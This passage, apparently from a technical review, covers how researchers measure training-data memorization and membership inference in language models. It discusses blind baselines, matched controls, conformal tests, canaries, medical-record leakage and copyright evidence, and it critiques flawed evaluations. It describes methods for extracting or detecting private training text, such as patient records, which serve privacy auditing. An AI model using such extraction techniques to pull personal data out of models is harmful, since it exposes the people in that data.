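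They measure both in bits. A text to which a model gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store with that model's help, so a better-predicted text takes less space. Unintended memorization is the space that the tested model saves beyond what a reference model already saves. In practice, with $\hat\theta$ for the tested model and $\theta$ for the reference, they estimate it as

$$\text{mem}_U(x) = \log_2 \frac{\max\{p(x \mid \hat\theta),\; p(x \mid \theta)\}}{p(x \mid \theta)}$$

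Suppose a passage takes 200 bits to encode with the reference model and 150 with the tested one. The tested model then holds 50 bits of unintended memorization about the passage. If the reference model encodes the passage in the same number of bits or fewer, the result is zero.

This works only if the reference predicts the passage as well as the tested model would have without training on it. A weaker reference might need 230 bits instead of 200, and the extra 30 would count as memorization although they reflect only the tested model's better general ability. A reference that has trained on the passage might need 170, which would hide 30 of the 50 memorized bits. In their experiments on real text, Morris and colleagues used references trained on all the tested model's data and much more. These references probably memorized less of each passage because it was a smaller part of their training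 data, but the resulting estimates of memorization could still be too low.

They also trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from, and found that the models could memorize at most about 3.6 bits per weight. If the same limit holds for a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have room for about 0.002 bits per token on average, or a tenth of a bit for a fifty-token passage. Such a model couldn't have memorized most of its data. It could still have memorized a particular passage completely, because its capacity need not be spread evenly across the data.

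In experiments on text without duplicates, the share of training passages that a model completed exactly fell as the dataset grew, until it nearly equalled the share for unseen passages. Morris and colleagues conclude that at this point all successful extraction is due to generalization. Cooper and colleagues object that the unseen passages weren't checked for near-duplicates of training text, which would inflate the share of those passages completed exactly. The comparison also uses averages, which could hide a few memorized passages among thousands. Real training data are also full of repeated text, which these experiments removed and which accounts for most extraction.

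### A baseline from the same model

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, avoid training a second model altogether. Their method splits a training sequence into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $s$, and compares the suffix's probability after its own prefix with its probability in general:

$$\frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)}$$

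For example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because the name is a common placeholder. The name would then also be fairly probable after other prefixes, so the ratio would be low. A name that the model gives only after one particular prefix has a high ratio.

To estimate $P(s)$, they average the suffix's probability over 5,000 prefixes drawn at random from the training data. A sequence counts as memorized if it passes two thresholds. The suffix's probability after its own prefix must be above 1% for four tokens or 0.01% for fifty, and the sequence's ratio must exceed the average ratio for a handful of stock phrases, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration". The second threshold doesn't guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

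They checked the ratio against counterfactual memorization on 50 sequences from Wikipedia, each ending in a name, training a separate small model without each sequence. The correlation was 0.71, so the ratio accounts for about half the variation in the measure it is meant to replace. With 50 sequences, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. This is encouraging for a method that needs so little compute, but the check covered only names, in models with 124 million weights. The main results concern models up to a hundred times larger and include much longer passages.

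The main results come from the open model families LLaMA and OPT. In the largest model of each family, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first threshold failed the second. Earlier methods would have called all of these sequences memorized. The share that failed was highest for four-token names, many of which belonged to politicians, celebrities and countries. The researchers also tested 1,000 sequences from a public data-extraction contest, each of which occurs only once in the training data. About 40% of those they would otherwise have called memorized also failed the second threshold.

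These percentages depend heavily on the first threshold. A 1% chance of producing a famous name is weak evidence of memorization, so it isn't surprising that a second test rejects most such cases. For fifty-token suffixes in the OPT models, the number that passed both tests ranged only from 4 to 29 as the researchers varied the second threshold. The finding corrects a loose definition of memorization, but it doesn't show that most published extractions of long passages were false.

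### Where the ratio misleads

Computing the ratio involves changing the prompt given to the same trained model, instead of retraining the model on different data and keeping the prompt fixed. This takes little compute, but it causes errors in both directions.

The general probability $P(s)$ comes from a model that has already trained on the text. If the text was widely copied, the model may have learned it so thoroughly that many different prefixes lead to it. That raises $P(s)$ and lowers the ratio, so memorization makes the text look common. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that exposure can raise both probabilities, and suggest that this is why their ratio levels off for the most strongly memorized sequences.

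The published examples of low-scoring text do not seem common. One is a scene, apparently from a novel, in which a ship's purser questions a woman named Emma about a job. Its score is 1.48. Taken literally, this means the passage is two-thirds as probable after random text as after its own opening, which is hard to believe of fifty tokens of fiction. The published scores may instead be averages per token. The whole passage would then be about 300 million times more probable after its own opening than after random text, and its score would be low only in comparison with other text. Meanwhile, some standard terms and conditions score high.

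Stock phrases are also an odd baseline, because they depend on their openings too. "Time and consideration" is very likely after "Thank you for your" and very unlikely after a random sentence. A memorized quotation could therefore fail the test, because it might depend on its prefix no more than a stock phrase does.

The opposite error occurs when the prefix reveals the answer. The ratio is high whenever a suffix is much more probable after its own prefix than elsewhere, whatever the reason. In the highest-scoring example that Tiwari and colleagues list for names, the suffix is "South Atlantic Sea Zone" and the prefix already contains "Sea Zone". An email address that can be inferred from its owner's name would also pass, as would the value of $2^{100}$ after a question asking for it.

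Asking a model to repeat a passage is the extreme case. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model tuned to follow instructions, 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it hadn't seen. It repeated both sets at about the same rate. The ratio would be very large for all 6,000 passages, but a comparison with matched controls would reveal the problem.

The methods would therefore disagree about some quite ordinary texts:

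| Text that the model completes | Retraining without one copy | Retraining without any copy | Ratio from the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A letter that appeared once and was memorized | Memorized | Memorized | Memorized |
| A licence that appeared thousands of times | Not memorized | Memorized | Possibly not memorized |
| An answer that the prompt contains | Not memorized | Not memorized | Memorized |

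Sampling error is also a problem. Tiwari and colleagues prove that their estimate of $P(s)$ is right on average and that its variance is at most $1/(4c)$ for $c$ random prefixes. With 5,000 prefixes, this allows a typical error of up to 0.007, which is far larger than the probability of a fifty-token passage. If a suffix is likely after only one prefix in a million, a sample of 5,000 will usually include no such prefix, and the ratio will come out too high.

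The ratio is still useful for sorting a long list of candidates if someone first removes those whose answers the prompt reveals. Tiwari and colleagues recommend it for ranking, not as a calibrated replacement for retraining. It also needs prefixes that resemble the training data, so they caution against applying it unchanged to chat models, whose later training changes the probabilities they assign to text.

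### Facts about one patient or about many

The distinction matters in practice for medical models, because a good one should infer illnesses that a record doesn't mention. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested EHRMamba2. This model was trained on a public collection of hospital records and predicts the next codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results.

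The researchers prompted it with part of a patient's record, after removing any code directly related to a sensitive condition, and generated hundreds of continuations. They flagged the patient if the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. With only demographic details in the prompt, they flagged nobody. With the first 50 codes of each record, they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions, and 72% of those patients had one, compared with 6% of patients overall.

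A competent doctor might do as well from the same 50 codes, so this may not be the serious leak it looks like. For one patient flagged for HIV, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and Tonekaboni and colleagues accepted the prediction as reasonable medical inference. They were more worried about a 48-year-old with a history of falls, for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, barely above the threshold. They saw no relevant cue in the record, but a doctor might disagree, since heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls.

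To test whether a sensitive prediction came from memorizing a patient or from a general pattern, the researchers changed details that identify the patient and left the rest of the prompt alone. If the prediction disappeared after a small change, they inferred that the model had memorized that person. They varied age because it is EHRMamba2's only demographic input. In the two cases they describe in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests that it came from a general pattern.

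The test has the same limitation as the ratio, because it changes the prompt and not the training data. A model might recognize a patient by an unusual sequence of laboratory tests. Changing the age would then make no difference, and a memorized record would pass as general knowledge. A prediction might also change with age for sound medical reasons and look like memorization. Two rare diagnoses received high scores for sensitive conditions, but one was dependence on sedatives, which already implies the substance abuse the test was meant to detect.

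Tonekaboni and colleagues compared 10,000 records from inside and outside the training data, and the model's confidence in the two groups didn't differ significantly. This makes widespread memorization less likely but can't show whether the model memorized a particular record. Retraining could show this, and it may be feasible here because EHRMamba2's design and training data are both public. A developer could train several versions that each leave out a random group of patients, as Zhang and colleagues did with documents. If versions that never saw the 48-year-old's record still predicted alcohol abuse about 31% of the time, the prediction would be an inference from the falls rather than a memory of the patient.

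## Finding controls that differ only in not having been trained on

An evaluator who can't retrain a model can still compare items from its training data with controls, as Luo and colleagues did with email addresses and Tonekaboni and colleagues did with hospital records. The comparison measures the effect of training only if the two groups are otherwise alike. In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported impressive results from such comparisons with language models. But many of their controls were newer than the training data, and a simple program could tell the two groups apart without using the model.

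### Membership inference and its score

Membership inference means trying to tell whether an item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) studied the basic case, in which someone has a record and can query the model but can't look inside it. One of the datasets held hospital discharge records, so learning that a person's record was in the training data also reveals that they had a hospital stay. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because an intruder could use them to learn private information like this.

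With a language model, the test gives each text a score and classifies it as a member if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens, which training on the text tends to raise. Predictable text also scores high, so many methods try to correct for predictability. One of them, Zlib, adjusts the score for how much the text can be compressed. Others subtract a second model's score or use only the least probable tokens.

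The usual measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The 52% to 58% that Wei and colleagues reported for texts seen once were AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58. A test that identifies a few members with near certainty can still have a low AUC, so many researchers also report the share of members a test identifies while wrongly flagging, say, 1% of non-members. Random guessing would identify 1% of members at that threshold.

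Neither measure means much if the two groups differ in some way besides whether the model was trained on them. If a developer put the same sentence at the start of every training document but left it out of the controls, a test could score almost perfectly by looking for that sentence, even if the model had memorized nothing. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with a similar example.

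### Controls from the wrong year

Researchers who study a commercial model can't choose its training data, so they often collect controls after it has been trained. WikiMIA, a dataset from 2023, consists of Wikipedia pages about events. Its members date from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 or later, so the labels are plausible for any model trained on Wikipedia between those dates. The best published test reached an AUC of 0.84 on it.

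Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) suspected that such results came from the gap in dates. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* reports their tests on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection with a randomly held-out portion that can supply controls. Across five tests and models with up to 12 billion weights, no AUC exceeded 0.6 except on computer code. The best test scored 0.579 on Wikipedia articles with the largest model. When they replaced the held-out articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the same test on the same model scored 0.796.

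Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, then showed how widespread the problem was. They built blind baselines, which try to tell members from non-members without using the model, for eight published datasets. These baselines matched or beat the best reported test on every dataset.

Their simplest method guesses that a text is a member if it contains no dates after a cutoff. On WikiMIA, this caught 52.3% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, compared with 43.2% for the best published test. A bag-of-words classifier, which considers which words a text contains but not their order, learned from 80% of the dataset and caught 94.7% of the members in the rest.

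The third method looks for rare clues to membership. It lists the words and short phrases in part of the dataset, picks those that are much more common in members than in non-members, and flags any new text that contains one. This worked well on a collection of books from Project Gutenberg, an online library. The dataset included only books first published between 1850 and 1910, to try to prevent a gap in dates. But the non-members had joined the library later, after it had changed the standard text at the start of its files. For instance, links that once ended in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Using such clues, the blind method caught 55.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and it still caught 16.6% when Das and colleagues applied it only to the text of the books.

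| Dataset | How the controls differed | False-positive rate | Members caught by best published test | Members caught by blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Written at least six years later | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg | Added to the library later | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Machine-translated into English | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv (research papers) | Written one month later | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

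The margin in the last row is too small to matter, and on two other datasets the blind baseline led by less than one percentage point of AUC. Duan and colleagues had created those two to demonstrate the effect of dates. The comparison also slightly favors the blind baselines, because the bag-of-words classifier learns from labelled examples and many of the published tests don't. But even if a blind baseline only roughly matches the published test, nobody can tell how much of the test's success came from the model's training. The tests may have detected some real membership, but results on these datasets can't establish that.

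Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, independently reached the same conclusion. Their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC between about 0.6 and 0.99 on six datasets. On WikiMIA, its most useful words were years. On the Gutenberg dataset, which Meeus had helped create, the blind AUC was still 0.89 after they cut the first and last tenth of each book. The remaining clues included racial slurs and old spellings such as "mediæval", which were less common in the books added later. The researchers counted at least ten new methods whose evaluations relied on such datasets. They ran several of these methods on the Pile's random split and got results close to chance.

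*FiMMIA* (2025) reports that severe differences between members and non-members persist in most of the recent text and image benchmarks it checked. It describes LAION-MI as mostly unaffected, although Das and colleagues had found clues in that dataset's captions. The results probably differ because *FiMMIA* used features of the images, and a blind baseline can find only the kinds of difference it tests for.

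### What tests find with better controls

Wang and colleagues got well-matched controls from models that had already finished training. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data and saved copies of the model during training, so the text a saved copy had already processed differs only by chance from the text it would process later. The researchers used a copy from near the end of the first pass through the data. Their blind baselines had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as they should, and six published tests on five sizes of model scored between 0.487 and 0.513. The standard error was about 0.013, so the experiment could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.52, but not one of 0.6.

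The same thing happened with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Earlier studies reported almost perfect membership inference, but they took members from one image collection and controls from another. Gomez (2026), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, used random samples from a single collection, and the AUC of every published test fell to about 0.51. Gomez also varied the size of the training set, and the AUC of one test fell from 0.94 to 0.51 as the set grew. The advantage of members over non-members is roughly proportional to the number of passes through the data divided by the number of items. A test that fails on a model trained once on hundreds of millions of items may therefore work on a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a small set. Gomez's new test, which needs access to the model's internals, also did better than the earlier ones.

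*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) provides the best evidence that near-chance results partly reflect weak tests. For each experiment, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained 128 reference models on random halves of a dataset. They then checked whether the tested model's score on a text was closer to the scores of reference models that had trained on that text or to the scores of those that hadn't. Because each model's training texts were chosen at random, the controls did not differ systematically from them in date or wording.

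Among models trained for one pass on the usual amount of data for their size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. The largest model, with about a billion, reached only 0.553. A 140-million-weight model reached 0.753 after one pass through a smaller dataset than usual and 0.797 after ten passes through one of the usual size. These models are tiny by current standards, and few evaluators could train 128 reference copies of a large one.

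An AUC near 0.7 is well above chance but far too low to justify accusing anyone of training on a particular text. Of the 1,000 texts the test ranked as most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 weren't in it. The model also wouldn't have reproduced the other 713 in ordinary use. Even the easiest of them would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the model to produce the next 50 tokens. Membership inference can therefore detect effects of training that are much too weak for the text to be extracted.

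Newer results suggest that success depends heavily on the kind of text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data and up to 32 billion weights. Two methods reached the best average AUC of 0.68, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest. On research papers, even the more effective methods averaged 0.50. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they averaged 0.88, and Zlib reached 0.99 with the largest model.

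Repetition doesn't fully explain the difference. The web pages in the study appeared nine times on average in the training data but were harder to detect than another set of maths problems that appeared 1.5 times. Ordinary web pages about maths were also hard to detect, so the subject alone isn't the reason. Membership tests may therefore be more useful for checking whether a model was trained on a set of exam questions than on a news article.

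### Building a set of controls

The most reliable way to get controls is for the developer to set aside a random share of the documents before training and train on the rest. The developer should remove duplicates from the whole collection before dividing it, because cleaning only one part makes the two parts different. Wang and colleagues give the example of a rare document that occurs twice. If only the training part is cleaned, one copy is removed when both land there, but both copies remain when they land in the held-out part.

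Without randomization, the evaluator has to match controls to candidates. Cooper and colleagues recommend controls that share the candidates' source, format, length and any other feature that could affect the score. One of their examples pairs Wikipedia entries from before a model's training cutoff with entries from after it. Given what happened with WikiMIA, that pairing is risky unless the dates are close together and a blind baseline confirms that the groups look alike.

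Meeus and colleagues narrowed the gap in dates by comparing research papers from the last month before a model's cutoff with papers from the following month. This reduced the blind AUC to 0.53, from 0.69 for an earlier dataset with a wider gap. But Das and colleagues found traces of the date in a similar dataset, where papers from the second month were about 25 times more likely to mention GPT-4, which had just come out. The approach also requires a known cutoff and a source that publishes often, so it would work better for newspapers than for crime novels.

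Shi and colleagues matched their groups more thoroughly. They took non-members from the same sources as the training data and discarded any that shared too much text with it. Where the developers had filtered a source by quality, Shi and colleagues chose non-members that had just missed the threshold and members that had just passed it. Finally, they searched for a set of members whose word frequencies, lengths and, where available, dates resembled those of the non-members.

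Replacing the matched members with random ones from the same sources changed the AUC of individual methods by as much as 0.42. On web pages about maths, the AUC of the simplest score rose by 0.29, while that of Zlib fell by 0.31. Badly matched controls can therefore hide membership as well as make it appear where there is none.

The evaluator should run a blind baseline before looking at any of the model's scores, and replace the controls if the baseline's AUC is clearly above 0.5. Trying to beat a strong baseline is seldom a good alternative, because a test can't improve much on 0.99 even if the model has memorized every member. A blind AUC of 0.5 is reassuring but not conclusive. Shi and colleagues got 0.50 from a bag-of-words classifier, but they had selected their members to have similar word frequencies, so this was the check they were most likely to pass. Differences in word order or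 phrasing could still account for some of the 0.68.

### Controls that the model has partly seen

A control is contaminated if the training data contained it or a close copy of it. Even a few contaminated controls can cause an evaluation to miss many real leaks.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 controls and sets the threshold so that only the top 10 pass, for an intended false-positive rate of 1%. If 20 of the controls are memorized training text and outscore all the others, the threshold will fall in the middle of the memorized texts' scores, and the test will miss about half of the real leaks. With clean controls, it would have caught nearly all of them.

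Contamination also lowers the AUC. If a share $f$ of the supposed controls score like members, the test can do no better than a coin toss on those, and the measured value is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = (1-f)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{f}{2}$$

With a true AUC of 0.9 and a fifth of the controls contaminated, the evaluator would measure 0.82.

Partial overlap is common. Duan and colleagues found that 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the average held-out Wikipedia article also occurred in the Pile's training data. For computer code, the figure was 77%. Much of this overlap is stock phrasing and quotation, which any new article would also contain, so it isn't obvious how much an evaluator should remove.

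Removing too many controls that overlap with the training data creates a new difference between the groups. When Duan and colleagues kept only medical papers with at most 20% overlap as controls, the AUC of the simplest test jumped from 0.51 to 0.78. They warned that this filter selects the controls least like the training data. Meeus and colleagues later ran their bag-of-words classifier on the filtered papers and also got 0.78, so the apparent improvement may have had nothing to do with membership. A milder filter that removed only controls sharing more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data left the blind AUC near 0.5 for everything except code. Evaluators should therefore repeat the blind baseline after removing copies.

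### Membership tests as proof in copyright disputes

Authors and publishers who suspect that a company trained on their work would like to prove it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, call such a demonstration a training-data proof and argue that membership inference can't provide one for a commercial model. To convince a judge, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used the work. For a work $x$ and training data $D$, this false-positive rate is

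$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big]$$

Here $f$ is a model trained on everything except $x$, $T$ is the score, and $S$ is the range of scores that counts as proof. To measure the rate directly, the accuser would have to train the model many times without the work, and outsiders lack the data and money to do that.

Testing the existing model on other texts measures the false-positive rate for those texts, which may differ from the rate for the article in question. If an article were so conventional that half of all models would give it a high score without having seen it, while no model gave the controls a high score, the rate measured on the controls would be zero but the true rate for the article would be 50%.

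An author might instead compare the published text with unpublished drafts, which the model can't have been trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that final versions differ from drafts, and that publishing a text changes what other people write. They imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but on none of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability in the text than "Leo Osborne", because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. They apply the same reasoning to a lawsuit in which authors cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books, since a model could learn to do that from reviews and encyclopedia entries.

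Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests which correctly identify a training item also tend to flag close neighbours that were not trained on. In their scenario, an auditor presents such a test in court, and the defendant discredits it by showing how often it is wrong about similar items. For example, a newspaper whose story closely follows a news agency's report could wrongly accuse a developer of training on its story when the developer had used only the agency's version.

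Zhang, Das and colleagues are right about large closed models, but their "cannot" doesn't hold in every case. Hayes and colleagues measured false positives properly for small models by training them repeatedly. A suggestive membership test might also help persuade a court to order disclosure of the training data, which would show directly whether the text was in it. The test shouldn't decide a case by itself, since more than a quarter of the texts ranked most likely to be members in Hayes and colleagues' experiment were non-members.

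Randomization solves the problem if a text's owner acts before publication. A news site could hide a canary, such as a random nine-digit number, in the code of each article. If a model hasn't trained on the canary, the chance that it ranks in the top $k$ of $N$ possible numbers is at most $k/N$, so the owner knows the false-positive rate without retraining a model or finding matching controls. Owners can also watermark their text by using a secret random key to favour certain words, and later check whether a model's output shows the same bias.

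Neither method helps with works that are already public. For those, Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend using a short prompt to extract a passage too long and unpredictable to match by chance.

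## Setting the threshold for calling something a leak

Reproducing a passage is good evidence of memorization if the passage is too long and unpredictable to match by chance, but researchers have to decide how long and how unpredictable is enough. They have often followed a convention, such as requiring an exact match of 50 tokens. Those who also test non-members, passages that were not in the training data, usually check only informally that the model reproduces far fewer of them than of passages it was trained on. Cooper and colleagues instead propose a rule with a known false-positive rate.

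### Ranking a candidate among controls

Their rule is a conformal test, which compares scores only by rank. Before looking at any scores, the evaluator fixes the prompts, the scoring method and the highest acceptable false-positive rate, $\alpha$. The score is usually the probability that the model gives to a passage after its own opening. The evaluator then scores $N$ controls and the candidate in exactly the same way and computes

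$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate}}{N+1}$$

If $p$ is no greater than $\alpha$, the evaluator claims that the model memorized the candidate. Otherwise they make no claim either way.

Suppose an evaluator has 19 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. A candidate that outscores all 19 gets $p = 1/20 = 0.05$ and meets the threshold for a leak. If exactly one control ties or beats it, $p$ rises to $2/20 = 0.10$ and the candidate no longer meets the threshold.

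The test works because a candidate that is really a non-member is just another control. Its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to twentieth, so it comes first 5% of the time. With 19 controls, the test can't support a stricter false-positive rate, however far the candidate outscores them, because it uses only the candidate's rank. In general, $N$ controls can't certify a rate below $1/(N+1)$. A rate of 1% takes at least 99 controls, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

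Some membership tests get around this limit by fitting a bell curve to the scores of reference models and estimating smaller rates from its tail. This needs fewer reference models, but the estimates are only as accurate as the curve's fit in the tail, where the evaluator has the least data to check it.

The certified rate is an average over all the sets of controls the evaluator might have drawn. If a set happens to contain only low scorers, the test is too easy to pass. With 19 controls, about one set in seven would let more than 10% of non-members pass. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate lies between 0.03% and 0.2% for 95% of sets.

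The guarantee also assumes that the controls resemble the candidates in everything that affects the score except membership. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the actual false-positive rate will be higher than the certified one.

### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose public training data let them check which passages it had trained on. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data, dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the ending exactly.

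| Length of ending | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% | 89% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

With 10-token endings, the model reproduced 377 members and 91 controls. The control matches are false positives, and they equal about 24% of the member matches. Someone who had tested only members would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorization. The comparison shows that a 10-token match is weak evidence that the model memorized any particular passage, but it can't show which of the 377 passages the model memorized.

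With 50-token endings, the model reproduced 37 members and one control. The floor is 0.04% rather than 0.02% because the formula adds one for the candidate. That control contained text from before the cutoff, so the floor is still too high.

The conventional 50-token minimum therefore works well here, but a much shorter one does not. Cooper and colleagues criticize *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of books, for counting runs of only five words as successful extraction. Its prompts also summarize the passage they are meant to elicit. The study excludes five-word runs that appear in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a match from separate words in the summary. The study did not test books outside the training data to measure how often this happens.

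Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no, so the researchers also scored each ending by its exact probability. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token ending had to have a probability above 95% to count as memorized, because the model assigned some of the controls a probability almost that high. A 50-token ending needed a probability of only about nine in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, they found memorization in 1.06% of members with the short endings and 2.64% with the long ones, even though the model reproduces long endings less often.

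At the strictest threshold, a false-positive rate of 0.02%, removing the twelve controls that turned out to contain older text raised the estimated memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Anyone who had trusted the publication dates would have missed most of the memorization that the test can detect.

As with WikiMIA, the gap in dates could also cause an error in the other direction. If the 2024 entries are harder for the model to continue because they mention unfamiliar people and events, the true floor for 10-token endings is above 1.84%, and false positives amount to more than 24% of the apparent extractions.

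The same method helps separate memorization from the better guessing of larger models, because it sets each model's threshold from that model's own scores on the controls. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimated memorization rate rose from 7.6% for a model with 7 billion weights to 11.4% for the one with 32 billion. At 0.1%, the estimate was 3.7% for both a 13-billion-weight model and the 32-billion-weight one. Larger models seem to memorize more of these passages, but the difference is hard to see if the evaluator counts only the strongest evidence.

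### Prompts that work on anything

An evaluator who runs the same procedure on controls can also discover that the procedure itself produces the matches. For example, when Cooper and colleagues asked an OLMo 2 model to repeat passages, it repeated 70.1% of those in its training data and 70.6% of those that were not. No candidate can score higher than controls the model has copied perfectly, so the conformal test flags no leaks in this case, whereas earlier researchers had to exclude such prompts by definition.

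The adversarial compression ratio, which Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues proposed in 2024, is a less obvious case. A program searches for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model produce a chosen sentence. If the string is shorter than the sentence, the sentence counts as memorized, on the theory that the missing information must have come from the model.

Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that makes Llama 2 13B produce the 17 tokens of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." They then tried a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained, and found a 22-token prompt for it. By the method's criterion, the model had memorized this remark too, though it could not have seen it in training. The prompt contained several of Brunson's words, including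 "worst" and "scenario", which the method allows.

This is a fair objection to the criterion, but it rests on a single, narrow success. Cooper and colleagues also relaxed the definition of success, because prompts that the original code accepted often failed to reproduce the sentence. They required an average probability of 90% per token, at which the model would produce all 23 tokens about one time in eleven. The method's inventors had run controls, including news sentences from after the training cutoff, and found no false positives, but they used a different family of models from the ones behind their main results. The Brunson example shows that the method can give a false positive on Llama 2. Measuring how often it does would take a few hundred comparable quotations. The example also doesn't establish whether the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it probably did, because the line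 is so famous.

### How much of a book a model has memorized

A publisher usually wants to know about one particular book, so there is no population to sample. Cooper and colleagues instead took four books from Books3, a collection in Llama 3.1's training data, and paired each with a newer book by the same author. They moved through each book in small steps, giving the 70-billion-parameter model 50 tokens at each step and computing the probability of the next 50. They rounded the highest probability in the newer book up to a power of ten and used that as the threshold for the older one.

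Newer books quote older texts, and a single famous line could push the threshold close to 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The researchers therefore used Anthropic's model Claude to search the web for the origins of the highest-scoring control passages. After a person had checked each one, they removed those that came from older sources.

| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Threshold | Share of the older book above it |
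|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | $10^{-21}$ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | $10^{-27}$ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | $10^{-24}$ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | $10^{-24}$ | One passage |

These thresholds are so low because each is a product of 50 token probabilities. A passage reaches $10^{-21}$ if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 38% on average. That is very good prediction for ordinary prose the model hasn't seen, and no passage in the cleaned control books did better. Some passages above the thresholds are still far too improbable for anyone to extract by sampling.

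*Killer Instinct* was in the training data like the other three, but its scores were nearly the same as those of the newer book by the same author. This makes it less likely that the method simply favours older books.

The thresholds have no known false-positive rate. Neighbouring passages share most of their text, so thousands of passages aren't thousands of independent controls, and another Dan Brown novel might have contained a higher-scoring passage than *The Secret of Secrets*. But the result doesn't depend much on exactly where the thresholds are set. When the researchers raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, the shares for the first three books fell only to 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

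They removed quotations from the newer books but not from the older ones, which is a more serious limitation for a copyright case. If *The Da Vinci Code* quotes a well-known text, or if websites quote *The Da Vinci Code*, the model may have memorized those passages without learning them from the novel. The census measures how much of the book's text the model has memorized, but a publisher would need other evidence to show where the model got it.

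### Asking more than once

Many evaluators ask the same question several times and count a success if any of the answers is right. If each independent try has a chance $g$ of succeeding by luck, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1 - (1-g)^k$$

For a four-option question, $g$ is 25%, and at least one of five guesses is right 76% of the time. If the model always answers leaked items correctly, at least one right answer in five tries multiplies the odds of a leak by only 1.3, compared with 4 for a right answer on a single try. *INFUSER* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, excludes multiple-choice tests from its repeated-sampling results for this reason.

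Allowing repeated tries does much less harm when the guessing floor is very low, and it can reveal leaks that a single try misses. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give the example of a 50-token ending that one model produces 16.2% of the time with ordinary sampling. Greedy decoding never produces it, because the correct 37th token is only the model's second choice. Ten sampled tries would produce it at least once 83% of the time. If the model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a comparable ending that was not in its training data, ten tries would raise that only to one in 100,000, so a success within ten tries would still be strong evidence of a leak.

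The evaluator has to give the controls as many tries as the candidates, counting each rewording as a try, and report how many there were. Someone who rewrites a prompt 40 times until a name comes out, and reports only the last version, has run a 40-try test without knowing how often 40 tries would produce the name by chance.

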